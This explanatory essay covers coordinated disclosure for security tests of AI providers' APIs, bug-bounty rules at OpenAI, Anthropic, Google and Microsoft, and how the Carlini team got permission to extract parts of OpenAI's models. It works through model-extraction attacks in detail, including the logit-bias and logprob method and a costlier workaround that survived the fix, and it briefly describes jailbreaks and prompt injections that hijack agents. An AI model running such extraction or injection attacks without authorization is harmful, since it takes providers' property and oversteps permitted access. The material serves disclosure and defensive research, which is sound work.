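# Responsible disclosure for security tests of AI providers' APIs

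## What is different about testing a model that only its provider runs?

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), which many people still call responsible disclosure, is the practice of telling whoever can fix a security flaw before telling the public. It developed for software that people install on their own computers. But companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run many of the strongest AI models on their own servers and sell access, so an outsider who wants to know how secure such a model is usually has to attack the company's live commercial service. The norms for these tests are based heavily on CVD, but they also have to cover whether the researcher may run the test at all, which CVD could mostly leave aside.

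Outside programs use such a model through an application programming interface (API). A customer opens an account, gets a secret key that identifies it, and sends requests over the internet. The provider computes an answer on its own machines, returns it and bills for the work. A request to a language model contains text and a few settings, and the answer contains text and sometimes the probabilities the model assigned to particular words. The model's parameters, the learned numbers that determine its behavior, stay on the provider's machines, so outsiders can learn about them only from the answers.

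### Between publishing everything and publishing nothing

*The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, part of a handbook from a coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University, describes the usual sequence. Someone discovers a flaw and reports it privately to the vendor, the organization that makes or maintains the product. The vendor checks the report, decides how urgent it is, and develops and tests a fix. The public then learns about the flaw and the fix together, and the people who run the software install the fix. A third party, the coordinator, may step in when the vendor does not answer or when many vendors share the flaw. The time between the private report and publication, often 90 days, is the disclosure window.

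This sequence is a compromise that came out of an argument over two worse arrangements. Bruce Schneier (2001), in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure*, recalled that in the early years of computing people who found a flaw quietly told the vendor and nobody else. CERT, which opened in 1988, became a clearing house that verified reports, alerted vendors, and published the details once a fix existed. But because publication waited for the fix, vendors faced no penalty for doing nothing. Some threatened researchers who wanted to go public, and many flaws stayed open for years. Frustrated researchers began to publish full details on mailing lists such as Bugtraq, the press reported them, and vendors hurried to repair what they had ignored. Attackers read the same lists, however, and in 2001 Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response center, called the practice "information anarchy."

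Schneier supported full disclosure but wanted researchers to give the vendor a few weeks' notice and then publish on the date they had set. At the time, CERT was giving vendors 45 days, and Microsoft was proposing 30. In *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*, Schneier (2007) argued that private notice works only because researchers can threaten to publish. He was a partisan in this dispute, but CERT/CC, which he had criticized for being too patient with vendors in its early years, now takes a position close to his. *Why Coordinate Vulnerability Disclosures?*, published by CERT/CC, places every disclosure between telling everyone everything at once and never telling anyone anything. It cites Carnegie Mellon research that found neither extreme socially optimal.

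The change of name from "responsible" to "coordinated" disclosure reflects the same bargaining. OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* explains the preference by noting that a disclosure involves at least two parties and that the reporter has their own interests.

### Whose machine is it?

A researcher who wants to attack a word processor, or an open-weight AI model, whose parameters anyone may download, can run a copy on a spare computer. She can work offline and crash it as often as she likes without anyone else noticing. She then has to decide only whom to tell, how much and when, and coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) answers those questions.

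When only the provider runs a model, the only copy to test is the one customers are using. According to *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025), the convention in security research is that testers should get explicit consent before they probe systems on third-party infrastructure, such as web services and cloud platforms. Under the same convention, they generally don't need consent to probe software on their own machines, even if the license agreement forbids it.

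Ordinary safety advice is also harder to follow. CERT/CC's *Avoid Unnecessary Risk in Finding Vulnerabilities* tells finders to use equipment they are authorized to use, to avoid production systems that hold real data or serve real users, and to work in virtual machines behind a firewall if possible. If finders cannot confine the effects of an exploit, it advises them to leave the exploit untested and report what they already know. An outsider cannot isolate a model that runs only on its provider's servers, so the provider would have to supply an isolated test environment. Without one, a test that overloads the service slows it down for other customers, and a test that breaks the separation between accounts exposes someone else's data. The researcher has also accepted terms of service to get an account, and those terms may prohibit the test.

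Web researchers faced this problem before AI researchers did. Dark Reading's *New Computer Security Institute report* describes a working group of web researchers, lawyers and U.S. Department of Justice agents. Some of the researchers said fear of prosecution would make them hesitate to report even a bug they had found by accident, and they grew more worried as they talked to the Justice Department members. Billy Hoffman, one of the researchers, sometimes left a required field on a web form blank to see how the site reacted. A federal participant told the group that anyone who knowingly uses a site in a way its owner did not intend has crossed a line. Hoffman came away thinking that leaving the field blank might be illegal.

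Permission to test is a separate question from when to publish. A researcher with full permission can still do harm by publishing too soon, and one who waits for the fix may already have broken a contract or a law by running the test.

This permission is called authorization. A provider can give it to everyone through a published policy, or to named people by agreement. In July 2026, the U.S. Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and Britain published advice on such policies for online services and software makers, *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*. It recommends a wide scope for testing, but exploitation only as far as a researcher needs to confirm that a flaw exists. It lists copying data and repeatedly accessing the system among the acts that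 a policy may prohibit. Those limits suit tests of a web server, where getting in once confirms the flaw, better than tests of an AI model, where a finding may rest on thousands of answers.

Three further arrangements build on authorization:

- A bug bounty is a program that pays outsiders for reports of flaws within a stated scope.
- A legal safe harbor is a promise not to take legal action over good-faith research that keeps to stated rules. HackerOne, a company that hosts disclosure programs for other organizations, offers one standard text for conventional systems and another for AI research.
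- A technical safe harbor is a promise not to suspend or block the accounts of good-faith researchers. It matters more for hosted models than for downloaded software, because a researcher who loses the account loses the object of study.

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors, found that 36% had no disclosure channel and only 18% explicitly addressed AI security in their disclosure documents.

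### A server bug, a leaky design and a jailbreak

Who can fix a flaw and how long the fix takes also depend on the kind of flaw a test finds. The most familiar kind is an ordinary server bug, such as an error in a provider's account system that lets one customer open another customer's stored conversations. This is a security vulnerability in the traditional sense because it is specific, somebody can fix it, and it breaks the system's confidentiality.

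Only the provider can make that repair, and hosting speeds it up. With installed software, a fix protects nobody until people install it. After Meltdown and Spectre, two processor flaws that became public in 2018, CERT/CC told committees of the U.S. Congress that this delay can become indefinite, since some users never hear of a patch and others decide against it. CERT/CC's *Deployment* explains that the provider of a hosted service both writes the fix and applies it to its own infrastructure, so customers need to do little or nothing. But the provider can also make the repair without mentioning it, and then customers do not learn that their conversations were exposed.

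A leak caused by the design of the API is different, because nothing has malfunctioned. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) gives the classic example. It studied services that sorted inputs into categories. Most of them returned each category with a confidence value, the probability that the model assigned to its answer. Customers find that number useful, but an attacker can also use it to copy the model.

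Take logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of model. It receives a list of *d* numbers, **x**, multiplies each by a secret weight, adds a secret constant β, and turns the sum into a probability:

f(**x**) = 1 / (1 + e^−(**w**·**x** + β))

An attacker who sees the probability can undo the last step, because ln(f / (1 − f)) = **w**·**x** + β. Each query gives one linear equation in *d* + 1 unknowns, the *d* weights and the constant. With *d* + 1 random queries, or three for a model with two inputs, the attacker can almost always solve for all of them.

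Here too only the provider can act, and it could switch the confidence values off quickly. But customers use those values, and removing them would not stop the leak. Tramèr and colleagues built attacks that needed only the category. For various model types, the resulting copies matched the original on more than 99% of possible inputs, though the attacks took up to 100 times as many queries. The provider has to weigh leakage against usefulness, which makes this a product decision as well as a repair.

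Behavioral flaws are even harder to fix. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its developer trained or configured it to refuse. For example, a model might refuse a dangerous request stated plainly but answer the same request when the user presents it as part of a story. The provider can retrain the model or filter its inputs and outputs, and businesses that build products on the API can add their own filters. A filter for one known wording may be quick to add, but other wordings will still work, so nobody can say when the repair is complete.

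The same input may also work against several companies' models. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *FLARE-AI* that companies do not by default pass on the reports they receive, so the finder has to notify each affected company. They also found that even experienced researchers struggle to work out where to send reports, and that many jailbreaks end up on social media instead.

Existing institutions have trouble classifying such findings. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) notes that providers' public guidance separates problems of model behavior from vulnerabilities in infrastructure or accounts. When Skylight Cyber found a weakness in Cylance's machine-learning malware detector, CERT issued a note about it, but the weakness received no number in CVE, the standard public catalog of vulnerabilities. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) uses that case to argue for a parallel process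 for flaws in models, with its own catalog. There is still disagreement about whether jailbreaks belong in any process modeled on coordinated vulnerability disclosure.

### How the 2016 researchers chose their targets

Tramèr and colleagues had to test live services, so they attacked models they had trained themselves. On BigML, a company that let customers train models and charge others for using them, they trained a decision tree on public credit data, put it behind a query interface and attacked it from a second account. The better of their two methods recovered the tree exactly with 1,150 queries in about ten and a half minutes. On Amazon's service, they trained a logistic regression on images of digits and extracted it with 650 queries in 70 seconds, for seven cents. They used only the public APIs and did not try to get around logins or access controls. To test more decision trees, they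 downloaded eight public models from BigML's gallery and attacked the copies locally.

They reported their results to the affected services in February 2016 and presented the paper at the USENIX Security conference that August. They gave notice after completing the work, as CVD calls for. According to Quartz's *Stealing an AI algorithm and its underlying data*, Google and Amazon called the findings "interesting" and said they would pass the information on to users.

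BigML was less receptive. On the company's blog, *Hype or Reality?* (atakancetinsoy, 2016) denied that the research exposed any security or privacy threat to the platform. The post argued that owners could already download their own models, that no BigML customer was charging for predictions, and that the only models then behind a query interface were the ones the researchers had put there. It compared the attack to defeating copy protection and suggested that intellectual property law would deter it. This was a fair answer for BigML in 2016, but it offered little reassurance to companies whose business depends on charging for access to a secret model. The post conceded that the work might matter to Amazon and Microsoft.

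Few researchers who attack language technology adopted the habit of notifying developers. Lent and colleagues examined 80 peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to 2024 and found none that declared a coordinated disclosure. This is partly because many of the papers attacked old public models or models the researchers had trained themselves, so there was less reason to warn anybody. But papers that attacked proprietary models, including OpenAI's, also did not report whether the researchers had told the company.

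The 2016 method also requires researchers to own the model they attack, which is a bigger limit now than it was then. Tramèr and colleagues could attack their own models because the services they studied let customers train them. The large language models that providers sell today belong to the providers. A researcher can still rehearse an attack on an open-weight model behind a homemade API, and that may show that the method works. But to show that a particular commercial service leaks its parameters, she has to extract some parameters that belong to the provider.

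## How did researchers get permission to extract part of OpenAI's models?

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) extracted parameters from OpenAI's models with the company's prior agreement. They recovered the complete last layer of two older models for less than $20 and measured the internal size of three others. Nine of the fourteen authors worked at Google DeepMind and one, Eric Wallace, worked at OpenAI. The rest came from universities, including Florian Tramèr, first author of the 2016 study.

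The researchers agreed on the test's targets, methods, limits and publication terms with OpenAI before they started.

### What a model's answers reveal about its last layer

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens. To choose the next token, the model first reduces the prompt to a list of *h* numbers, where *h* is called the hidden dimension, or width. The last layer multiplies that list by a matrix **W**, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a raw score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

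The 100,000 logits are all computed from a few thousand numbers, so they can't vary freely. Take a toy model with a hidden dimension of 2 and a vocabulary of 4. Let the rows of **W** be (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1), so that the hidden numbers (a, b) produce the logits (a, b, a + b, a − b). Three prompts that lead to the hidden numbers (2, 1), (1, 3) and (4, 7) then give these outputs:

- (2, 1, 3, 1)
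- (1, 3, 4, −2)
- (4, 7, 11, −3)

An attacker sees only the outputs, but she can check that the third equals the first plus twice the second. However many more prompts she sends, every new output will be a mixture of the first two. The number of independent outputs, called the rank, never exceeds 2, so she can infer that the hidden dimension is 2. If it were 3, a third output would almost certainly not be a mixture of the other two.

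The outputs also reveal most of **W**. If she writes the first two outputs side by side as columns, she gets a 4-by-2 matrix that equals **W** multiplied by an unknown 2-by-2 matrix. She can't remove that unknown factor, because a model with every hidden number doubled and every entry of **W** halved would give exactly the same answer to every query. Carlini and colleagues prove this for the usual language-model designs, so they describe the layer as recovered "up to symmetries."

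Real outputs contain rounding errors, so the rank is never as clear as in the toy example. The researchers instead computed singular values, which measure how much the outputs vary in each independent direction, and looked for the point where the values suddenly drop. They first tried this on six open-weight models, whose true widths they could check. For five of them, the result was off by at most one. For GPT-2 Small, the method gave 757 instead of 768, apparently because the model actually uses only 757 directions at normal precision.

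### How two harmless options exposed the logits

No commercial API returned the full list of logits. OpenAI's API returned log probabilities, or logprobs, for only the five most likely tokens. But its logit bias option let customers raise or lower the logits of up to 300 chosen tokens by as much as 100 each.

In Security Cryptography Whatever's *Cryptanalyzing LLMs with Nicholas Carlini* (2025), Carlini explained that the option to bias the model's output dated from the launch of GPT-3, when the API was mainly for people who wanted to study the model. If someone asked it many yes-or-no questions and found that it leaned toward "yes", they could use the option to make the two answers equally likely.

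Used together, the two options let an attacker read any logit. She adds a large bias *B* to four obscure tokens, which pushes them into the top five next to the token that would normally have come first. The API then returns logprobs for all five. Softmax subtracts the same quantity from every logit, so that quantity cancels when she compares two tokens. Write *z* for a logit before the bias and *y* for a returned logprob, with *i* for an obscure token and *R* for the normal favorite:

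z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B

Suppose *B* is 100 and the API returns −1 for the obscure token and −96 for the favorite. The difference is −1 + 96 − 100 = −5, so the obscure token's logit was originally 5 below the favorite's. She repeats this four tokens at a time until she has the whole list for one prompt, then starts on another prompt. To measure only the width, she can stop after slightly more than *h* tokens per prompt, which is much cheaper than extracting the layer.

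As in the 2016 attacks, every one of these requests was something a paying customer was allowed to send.

### From proof of concept to publication

The team gave its own timeline in a blog post, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024):

- **2020:** The authors find the method but see no interesting use for it.
- **October 2023:** They realize that it would work on the APIs of commercial language models.
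- **November 2023:** They build a proof of concept.
- **December 2023:** They notify every service they know to be vulnerable. They also send the attack to several popular services that are not, because a variant might work there.
- **Early 2024:** After a 90-day disclosure window, Google changes its API. OpenAI follows on March 3.
- **March 2024:** They publish the paper.

If the full 90 days had passed by March 3, the notices went out no later than December 4.

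The researchers do not name the system they used for the November proof of concept. It may have been an open-weight model behind a homemade interface or a live service. They write that OpenAI approved the work before they extracted any last-layer parameters, and that they chose their five targets from the models available on January 1, 2024. Neither statement rules out trial queries to a live API in November. A few requests to see how logit bias behaves would be ordinary use of the product, but sending enough requests to measure a model's width would already be carrying out the attack.

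The written accounts don't give a date for OpenAI's approval either. In interviews, Carlini put the permission before the notices, but he was summarizing months of work in a few sentences. The written accounts do establish that OpenAI consented before the extraction, which is the order that matters most for authorization.

### What the lawyers agreed to

Carlini needed permission from both Google, his employer, and OpenAI. He said in Latent Space's *Why you should write your own LLM benchmarks* that he first wrote to Google's lawyers that he would like to steal OpenAI's models, and they answered, "under no circumstances." When he asked what would happen if OpenAI agreed, they said that would be fine. He then emailed people he knew at OpenAI, who were willing as long as he deleted everything afterward, and he asked whether their general counsel could put that in writing. The two legal departments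 talked, and the team ran the attack once the agreements were in place.

Carlini described more of the terms in a podcast episode, *Nicholas Carlini (Google DeepMind)* (2025). The team worked on an isolated virtual machine and destroyed the data afterward. OpenAI would confirm whether the results were right, and it asked the researchers not to release what they had extracted.

OpenAI's confirmation mattered to the researchers because nobody outside the company had a copy of these layers to compare with. Without it, they could have shown that their method produced a matrix, but not that it was the right one. Carlini told Security Cryptography Whatever that he sent OpenAI the extracted weights, asked if they were correct, and was told they were. OpenAI also benefited, because it heard about the leak months before the public did and could decide which numbers stayed secret.

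The paper reports these results:

| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of measuring it | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | extracted for $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | extracted for $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | not extracted; estimated $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | not extracted; estimated $2,000 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | not extracted; estimated $8,000 |

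Carlini and colleagues chose these five models because they were the only production models they could get advance permission to test. Although the price was low, measuring the width of ada took up to 2 million queries, and each GPT-3.5 model took up to 40 million. A provider that noticed this much traffic without having agreed to it would have good reason to block the account.

"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" gives conflicting accounts of how far the researchers went. The main text says that both attacks, measuring the width and stealing the whole layer, "worked for all five of these models." But a note to the table marks the layer attack as "not implemented" on babbage-002 and the two GPT-3.5 models, to protect the weights, and gives only estimated costs for them. The abstract also treats the cost for GPT-3.5 as an estimate, and the blog post claims the full layer only for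 ada and babbage. In the 2025 podcast episode, however, Carlini said the team had correctly stolen GPT-3.5's last layer. The table is probably right, because it is the most specific account and the only one that gives a reason.

### Proving the flaw without taking the weights

For $2,000, the researchers could have extracted the last layer of a GPT-3.5 model that OpenAI was then selling, but they decided to prove the flaw indirectly. They ran the complete attack on ada and babbage, and OpenAI confirmed that the extracted matrices matched, apart from the unavoidable unknown factor. On the GPT-3.5 models, they measured only the width, which OpenAI also confirmed. They could use the width and the number of tokens to estimate how many queries it would take to extract the full layer.

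A correct width measurement is convincing evidence that the layer attack would also work, because the attack needs the same kind of data, only more of it, and the mathematics does not depend on which model produced the data. The cost of the attack remains an estimate. A provider could decide whether to change its API without seeing GPT-3.5's last layer extracted.

Measuring and stealing overlap more than the table suggests. The logits that reveal the width also determine the rows of **W** for the tokens used in the measurement, up to the same unknown factor. The GPT-3.5 data was therefore sensitive even though nobody had set out to extract the layer, and deleting it served a real purpose.

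The researchers published the widths of ada, babbage and babbage-002 because OpenAI had since deprecated those models and releasing the numbers could no longer do harm. They withheld the widths of the GPT-3.5 models at OpenAI's request.

These restraints limited the research. Readers must rely on the authors' report that OpenAI confirmed the GPT-3.5 measurements. After the main experiments, the team also worked out how to tell from a model's outputs which of two common normalization methods it uses. They could apply this to ada and babbage but not to GPT-3.5, because they had already deleted that data.

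Despite the blanks in its table, the paper won a best paper award at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning, according to TWIML's *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model with Nicholas Carlini*. That should reassure researchers who fear that a provider's conditions will make their work unpublishable.

The researchers still knew the number after the files were deleted. Carlini joked in the podcast episode that the people who know how big GPT-3.5 is are OpenAI's current and former employees "and me." At the time of the test, he worked for one of OpenAI's main competitors. So OpenAI was trusting particular people to keep quiet, and no technical safeguard could have replaced that trust.

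### Could an outsider get the same agreement?

The agreement was possible largely because of Carlini's position. He was well known for attacking machine-learning systems, he knew people at OpenAI to write to, and his employer had lawyers who could negotiate with OpenAI's. One of his co-authors, Wallace, worked at OpenAI, but the paper does not describe his part in obtaining permission or when he joined the project, and Carlini's own account mentions only people he knew there. Having an OpenAI employee as a co-author would at least have made it easier to check results and agree on what to publish.

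An academic without such contacts would have a harder time getting an answer. A provider has little to gain by replying to a stranger who asks permission to extract part of its model, and a lot to worry about if the stranger is careless with the data. The academic would, however, avoid the one additional obstacle Carlini faced, which was having to persuade a competitor's legal department first.

Google's PaLM-2 was also vulnerable to the attack, and most of the authors worked for Google, yet the results cover only OpenAI's models. The authors do not say whether they asked other providers and were refused, so we can't tell from this case how often such requests succeed. It does show that a provider may agree to a narrow request. An outsider would lack an existing relationship with the provider but could offer most of the same terms: a short list of targets, full extraction only from old models,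 private confirmation, deletion, and a veto over a few numbers.

### The same leak, found without an agreement

While the disclosure window was still open, three researchers at the University of Southern California independently measured GPT-3.5. For *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) queried the version of gpt-3.5-turbo labeled 0125 between February 1 and 19, 2024, about two weeks before OpenAI changed its API. They had noticed the same limit on the rank of the outputs and used the same two options to get around the API's restrictions. Their paper doesn't mention asking OpenAI for permission or notifying it, though they may have contacted the company privately. It presents the work as research that any customer could do.

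They also published an estimate of the model's width. In nearly 6,000 outputs, they found that the singular values dropped somewhere between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They took this to be an overestimate, because faulty outputs can only raise the apparent rank, and guessed that the true width was 4,096, since designers traditionally choose powers of two. From this width, they inferred that the model probably had about 7 billion active parameters.

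OpenAI had asked Carlini's group to keep the width of GPT-3.5 private, but within weeks another group, which had made no such promise, published an estimate of it. That estimate deserves some caution because it relies on a tradition of choosing powers of two for model widths. The tradition is weaker than the second group suggests, since babbage-002 has a width of 1,536 and several of Meta's open LLaMA models also have widths that are not powers of two. The second group also tested a later version of GPT-3.5 than Carlini's group did.

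The two groups disagreed more about what they had found than about how dangerous it was. Finlayson and colleagues preferred to call the leak a feature. The set of outputs a model can produce works like a signature, so customers could use it to check whether a provider had quietly replaced or retrained the model they were paying for. If the probabilities changed but the signature stayed the same, the provider had probably altered a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. An auditor could also catch a company selling access to somebody else's open-weight model in breach of its license. They saw little harm in the leak, because knowing the width does not let a competitor rebuild the model or improve its own. They concluded that providers did not need to change their APIs.

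Carlini and colleagues agreed that there were "no immediate practical consequences" of learning the last layer, and they saw no obvious way to extend the attack to a second one. But they worried that if a few cheap queries could recover one layer exactly, a later attack might recover more, and they wanted providers to design their APIs with that risk in mind.

I think Finlayson's group has the stronger argument about immediate harm if nobody can extract more than the width and one layer. But a provider could not know in early 2024 that nobody would extend the attack, and it had no way to undo an extraction. Giving OpenAI time to decide did the public little harm, although customers who wanted to audit their provider did lose something, and nobody represented them in the talks between the two legal departments.

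When someone else finds a flaw that is still private, as Finlayson did, security researchers call it independent rediscovery. The chance of this happening affects how long a flaw can stay secret. Carlini's group cited Finlayson's work as evidence that the attack was simple enough for malicious people to find as well. In the 2025 podcast episode, Carlini instead stressed that the weakness had been in OpenAI's API for three years before anybody found it. Both can be true, because few people had been looking at first, and by late 2023 several groups had started to study what logprobs reveal. During the disclosure window, two other projects published similar methods for recovering the full list of logits, one of them in a paper that Carlini and Tramèr had co-written. Those methods made up half of the attack, though they did not expose a model's width by themselves.

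### What happened to the two options

OpenAI kept both options but stopped them from working together. Developers noticed at once. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Logit_bias does not work now*, one reported that since March 3 the bias still steered the model's answers but no longer changed the returned logprobs. He had been setting a bias of 100 on a few tokens so that the top logprobs would cover only those, and he asked for a workaround. A contributor to another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, found that the API would now return the top 20 logprobs instead of five, so OpenAI was providing more of the ordinary information even though it had blocked the combination that leaked the rest.

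The change also disabled methods that people were using for other purposes. Finlayson's *Obtaining logprobs from an LLM API* had explained how any customer could use logit bias to recover the probability of every token. A later reworking of the same mathematics, *llm api probs*, opens with a warning that the methods no longer apply to OpenAI, which now returns logprobs calculated before any bias is applied.

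In July 2026, OpenAI still offered logit bias on supported models, with the same range of −100 to 100, although Carlini had joked to Security Cryptography Whatever that he had "killed" it. Around January 2025, a developer had reported in *API parameter logit_bias is non-functional, not affecting output at all* that it had no effect on several models.

The fix also did not make extraction impossible. An attacker who can set a bias but sees no useful logprobs can raise one token's bias step by step until the model picks that token, then use the bias needed to work out how far behind the token was. In tests by Carlini and colleagues, the most precise version of this approach took 3.7 queries per logit, about fifteen times the quarter of a query needed when biases and logprobs could be used together. Finlayson and colleagues pointed out that someone who has paid once to map a model's possible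 outputs can share the map, and that each further output is then far cheaper to recover.

Removing logit bias would have stopped both groups' attacks. Anthropic had never offered it, so the team's blog post lists Anthropic among the providers that were not vulnerable. But OpenAI's customers use the option to block unwanted words and keep answers in a fixed format, and OpenAI chose to keep it and make the attack more expensive.

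## What testing do providers' published policies allow?

Carlini's team could negotiate with OpenAI's lawyers, but most researchers have to rely on the permission a provider gives to everyone, usually in a disclosure policy or bug bounty rules. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all publish such rules. All four companies welcome searches for server bugs and exclude ordinary jailbreaks from their public bounties. They differ on attempts to steal a model's parameters, and none clearly permits an attack like the one Carlini's team carried out.

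### What the four companies' rules cover

OpenAI spreads its rules over several documents. It runs its security bounty on Bugcrowd, a company that hosts disclosure programs, and the July 2024 rules for that bounty cover researchers' conduct during a test. OpenAI has since raised the rewards and may have changed the conduct rules, so researchers should check the current page before relying on them. On November 20, 2025, OpenAI published a separate policy on cataloging flaws, which includes a target for answering reports. It opened a second bounty, for safety problems, in March 2026.

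Anthropic has published two overlapping sets of rules. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) covers every internet-facing system the company owns, operates or controls. On May 7, 2026, Anthropic issued rules for a public bounty on HackerOne, and it closed its older disclosure program there to new reports. The 2025 policy still matters because the file on Anthropic's website that lists where to report flaws still linked to it in June 2026.

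Google has a bug bounty for AI products. According to Particle News, it focuses on Google Search, the Gemini apps and the main Workspace applications, with lower tiers for other products. Businesses that buy access to models through Google's cloud may fall under a different program. Google's *Cloud Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* cover, in principle, any Google Cloud product that handles reasonably sensitive user data.

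Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, last revised in April 2026, covers the consumer version of the Copilot assistant. A companion guide lists the kinds of AI flaw that count as vulnerabilities and gives the severity of each.

| Program | Systems in scope | Model attacks | Whose accounts | Where to report | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty | ChatGPT, Codex, the API and other products | Jailbreaks out; papers on leaked weights go to a separate address | The researcher's own, unless OpenAI authorizes others | Bugcrowd | Aims to acknowledge within 3 business days |
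| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | AI abuse risks across OpenAI's products | Hijacked agents and leaks of proprietary information in; jailbreaks out | Same as the security bounty | Bugcrowd | — |
| Anthropic bug bounty | Infrastructure and code | Jailbreaks and other content problems out | The researcher's own, opened with a HackerOne email alias | HackerOne; jailbreaks go to a separate address | Acknowledges within 3 business days |
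| Google AI bounty | Search, Gemini apps, Workspace and other AI products | Model theft in; jailbreaks out | — | Google's bug-hunting site; jailbreaks through the product itself | — |
| Microsoft Copilot bounty | Consumer Copilot on the web, in Windows, on phones and in chat apps | Model theft in; jailbreaks out; flaws in OpenAI's models go to OpenAI | A personal test account | Microsoft's researcher portal | — |

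A dash means the cited rules and news reports do not address the point. Google's entries come mostly from news reports, so the company may have a rule even where the entry is a dash.

OpenAI and Anthropic promise to acknowledge a researcher's report within three business days, but neither commits to a date for a fix.

### Why the bounties exclude jailbreaks

A bounty normally pays the first person to report a flaw, so the company has to decide whether two reports describe the same one. In *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, Google explained that this is hard with jailbreaks because the similarity of two prompts doesn't show whether they exploit the same weakness. Google added that a jailbreak typically affects only the session of the user who typed it, which makes the harm to other users hard to assess. In its 2024 rules, OpenAI also cited the lack of a direct fix for most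 safety problems in models.

The companies do pay for some attacks that work through a model's behavior. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them as though they came from the user. Google pays for some injections that make the model do something harmful, but excludes those that only change what it writes. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists prompt injections among the exclusions, alongside jailbreaks, while Particle News describes a qualifying attack in which a prompt injection unlocks a smart lock through Google Home.

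Microsoft makes a similar distinction. It rates a prompt injection Critical, its highest rating, if the injection lets an attacker steal another user's data without that user clicking anything, and Important if the user has to click. Microsoft does not normally pay a bounty for an injection that has no security impact on anyone but the attacker.

The usual test is whether the attack has a victim other than the person running it. This makes sense for a program that protects customers from intruders. But it leaves out cases where a user asks a model for help with a weapon and gets it, because the people at risk are neither the provider's customers nor parties to the conversation.

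"Out of scope" can also mean either that the company won't pay for a finding or that the policy does not cover the test at all. Anthropic's 2026 bounty excludes certain flaws from "rewards." Anthropic's 2025 policy excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" from the policy itself, and its promise not to sue protects only research that follows the policy. A researcher who reads an exclusion as only a refusal to pay may therefore run a test that the promise does not protect.

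### OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty

On March 25, 2026, OpenAI opened a public bounty for safety and abuse problems that do not qualify as security vulnerabilities. The Safety Bug Bounty covers three main areas:

- **Agents**, meaning products that take actions for a user, such as browsing or sending messages. Reports may show an outsider's text hijacking someone's agent, or an agent doing something harmful for another reason.
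- **Proprietary information**, including model answers that reveal proprietary information related to reasoning.
- **Account and platform integrity**, such as ways to get around a ban or a control against automated use.

OpenAI runs a security bounty and a newer bounty for abuse and safety risks. Staff from both review the reports and can move them from one program to the other. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* says the newer bounty follows the security bounty's rules, with some additions, and offers a top reward of $7,500 for reports of severe, consistently reproducible problems that include clear remedies.

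For reports of hijacked agents, OpenAI requires the attack to work at least 50% of the time. Engineers can usually reproduce an ordinary server bug every time, or predictably with the right timing. A language model may produce different answers to the same input, so a web page that hijacks an agent on one visit may fail to do so on the next. A minimum success rate keeps engineers from investigating one-off failures and makes it easier to tell whether a fix has worked.

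A 50% threshold is high if the purpose is to measure danger to users. An attack that works 20% of the time would fall below it, but if a thousand agents visited the page, about 200 would follow the attacker's instructions.

The announcement also doesn't state how many trials a researcher has to run, which matters when an attack's success rate is near the threshold. Suppose she tries an attack ten times and reports it if it works at least five times. An attack with a true success rate of 40% would pass that test about 37% of the time, and one with a true rate of 60% would fail it about 17% of the time. More trials would give a better estimate but would also mean more attacks on a live service.

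This second bounty also excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI's examples are getting a model to use rude language or to provide information that anyone could find with a search engine. OpenAI will consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps." Jailbreaks often don't meet the second condition, for the reason OpenAI gave in 2024.

### Anthropic's public bounty

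Anthropic's May 2026 rules are mostly meant to separate real reports from noise. Researchers must open test accounts with a HackerOne email alias and include their HackerOne username in each request, so that the company can tell their traffic from criminals'. They must also supply a working proof of concept, and Anthropic may close false or theoretical reports generated by automated scanners or AI. New features released as previews or betas count as "non-core" for their first month.

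The model exclusion no longer includes the phrase about adversarial testing from the 2025 policy. The bounty now excludes "issues related to model content and responses," such as jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. As worded, this exclusion is narrower, because a researcher can attack a model without trying to get objectionable content from it.

Treating the new wording as permission would be risky, however. Anthropic still describes the bounty as a search for vulnerabilities in "our infrastructure and code," and the older policy, with its broader exclusion, was still on the website after the bounty opened. The two texts also give different email addresses for jailbreak reports. A researcher whose plan depends on the difference between them should first write to Anthropic, which invites researchers to do so in both texts.

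### Looking for a server bug

Suppose a researcher suspects that one customer of a provider's API can open another customer's file by changing an ID number in a request. She creates two accounts, uploads a harmless file from the first and tries to read it from the second.

OpenAI's 2024 rules explicitly permit security testing: "You are authorized to perform testing in compliance with this policy." They limit a researcher to her own accounts, so she needs two to test whether one account can open another's files. If the second account opens the first's file, she has proved the flaw and has no reason to try a stranger's file number. If a stranger's file appears anyway, she must stop, report it at once and delete any copies.

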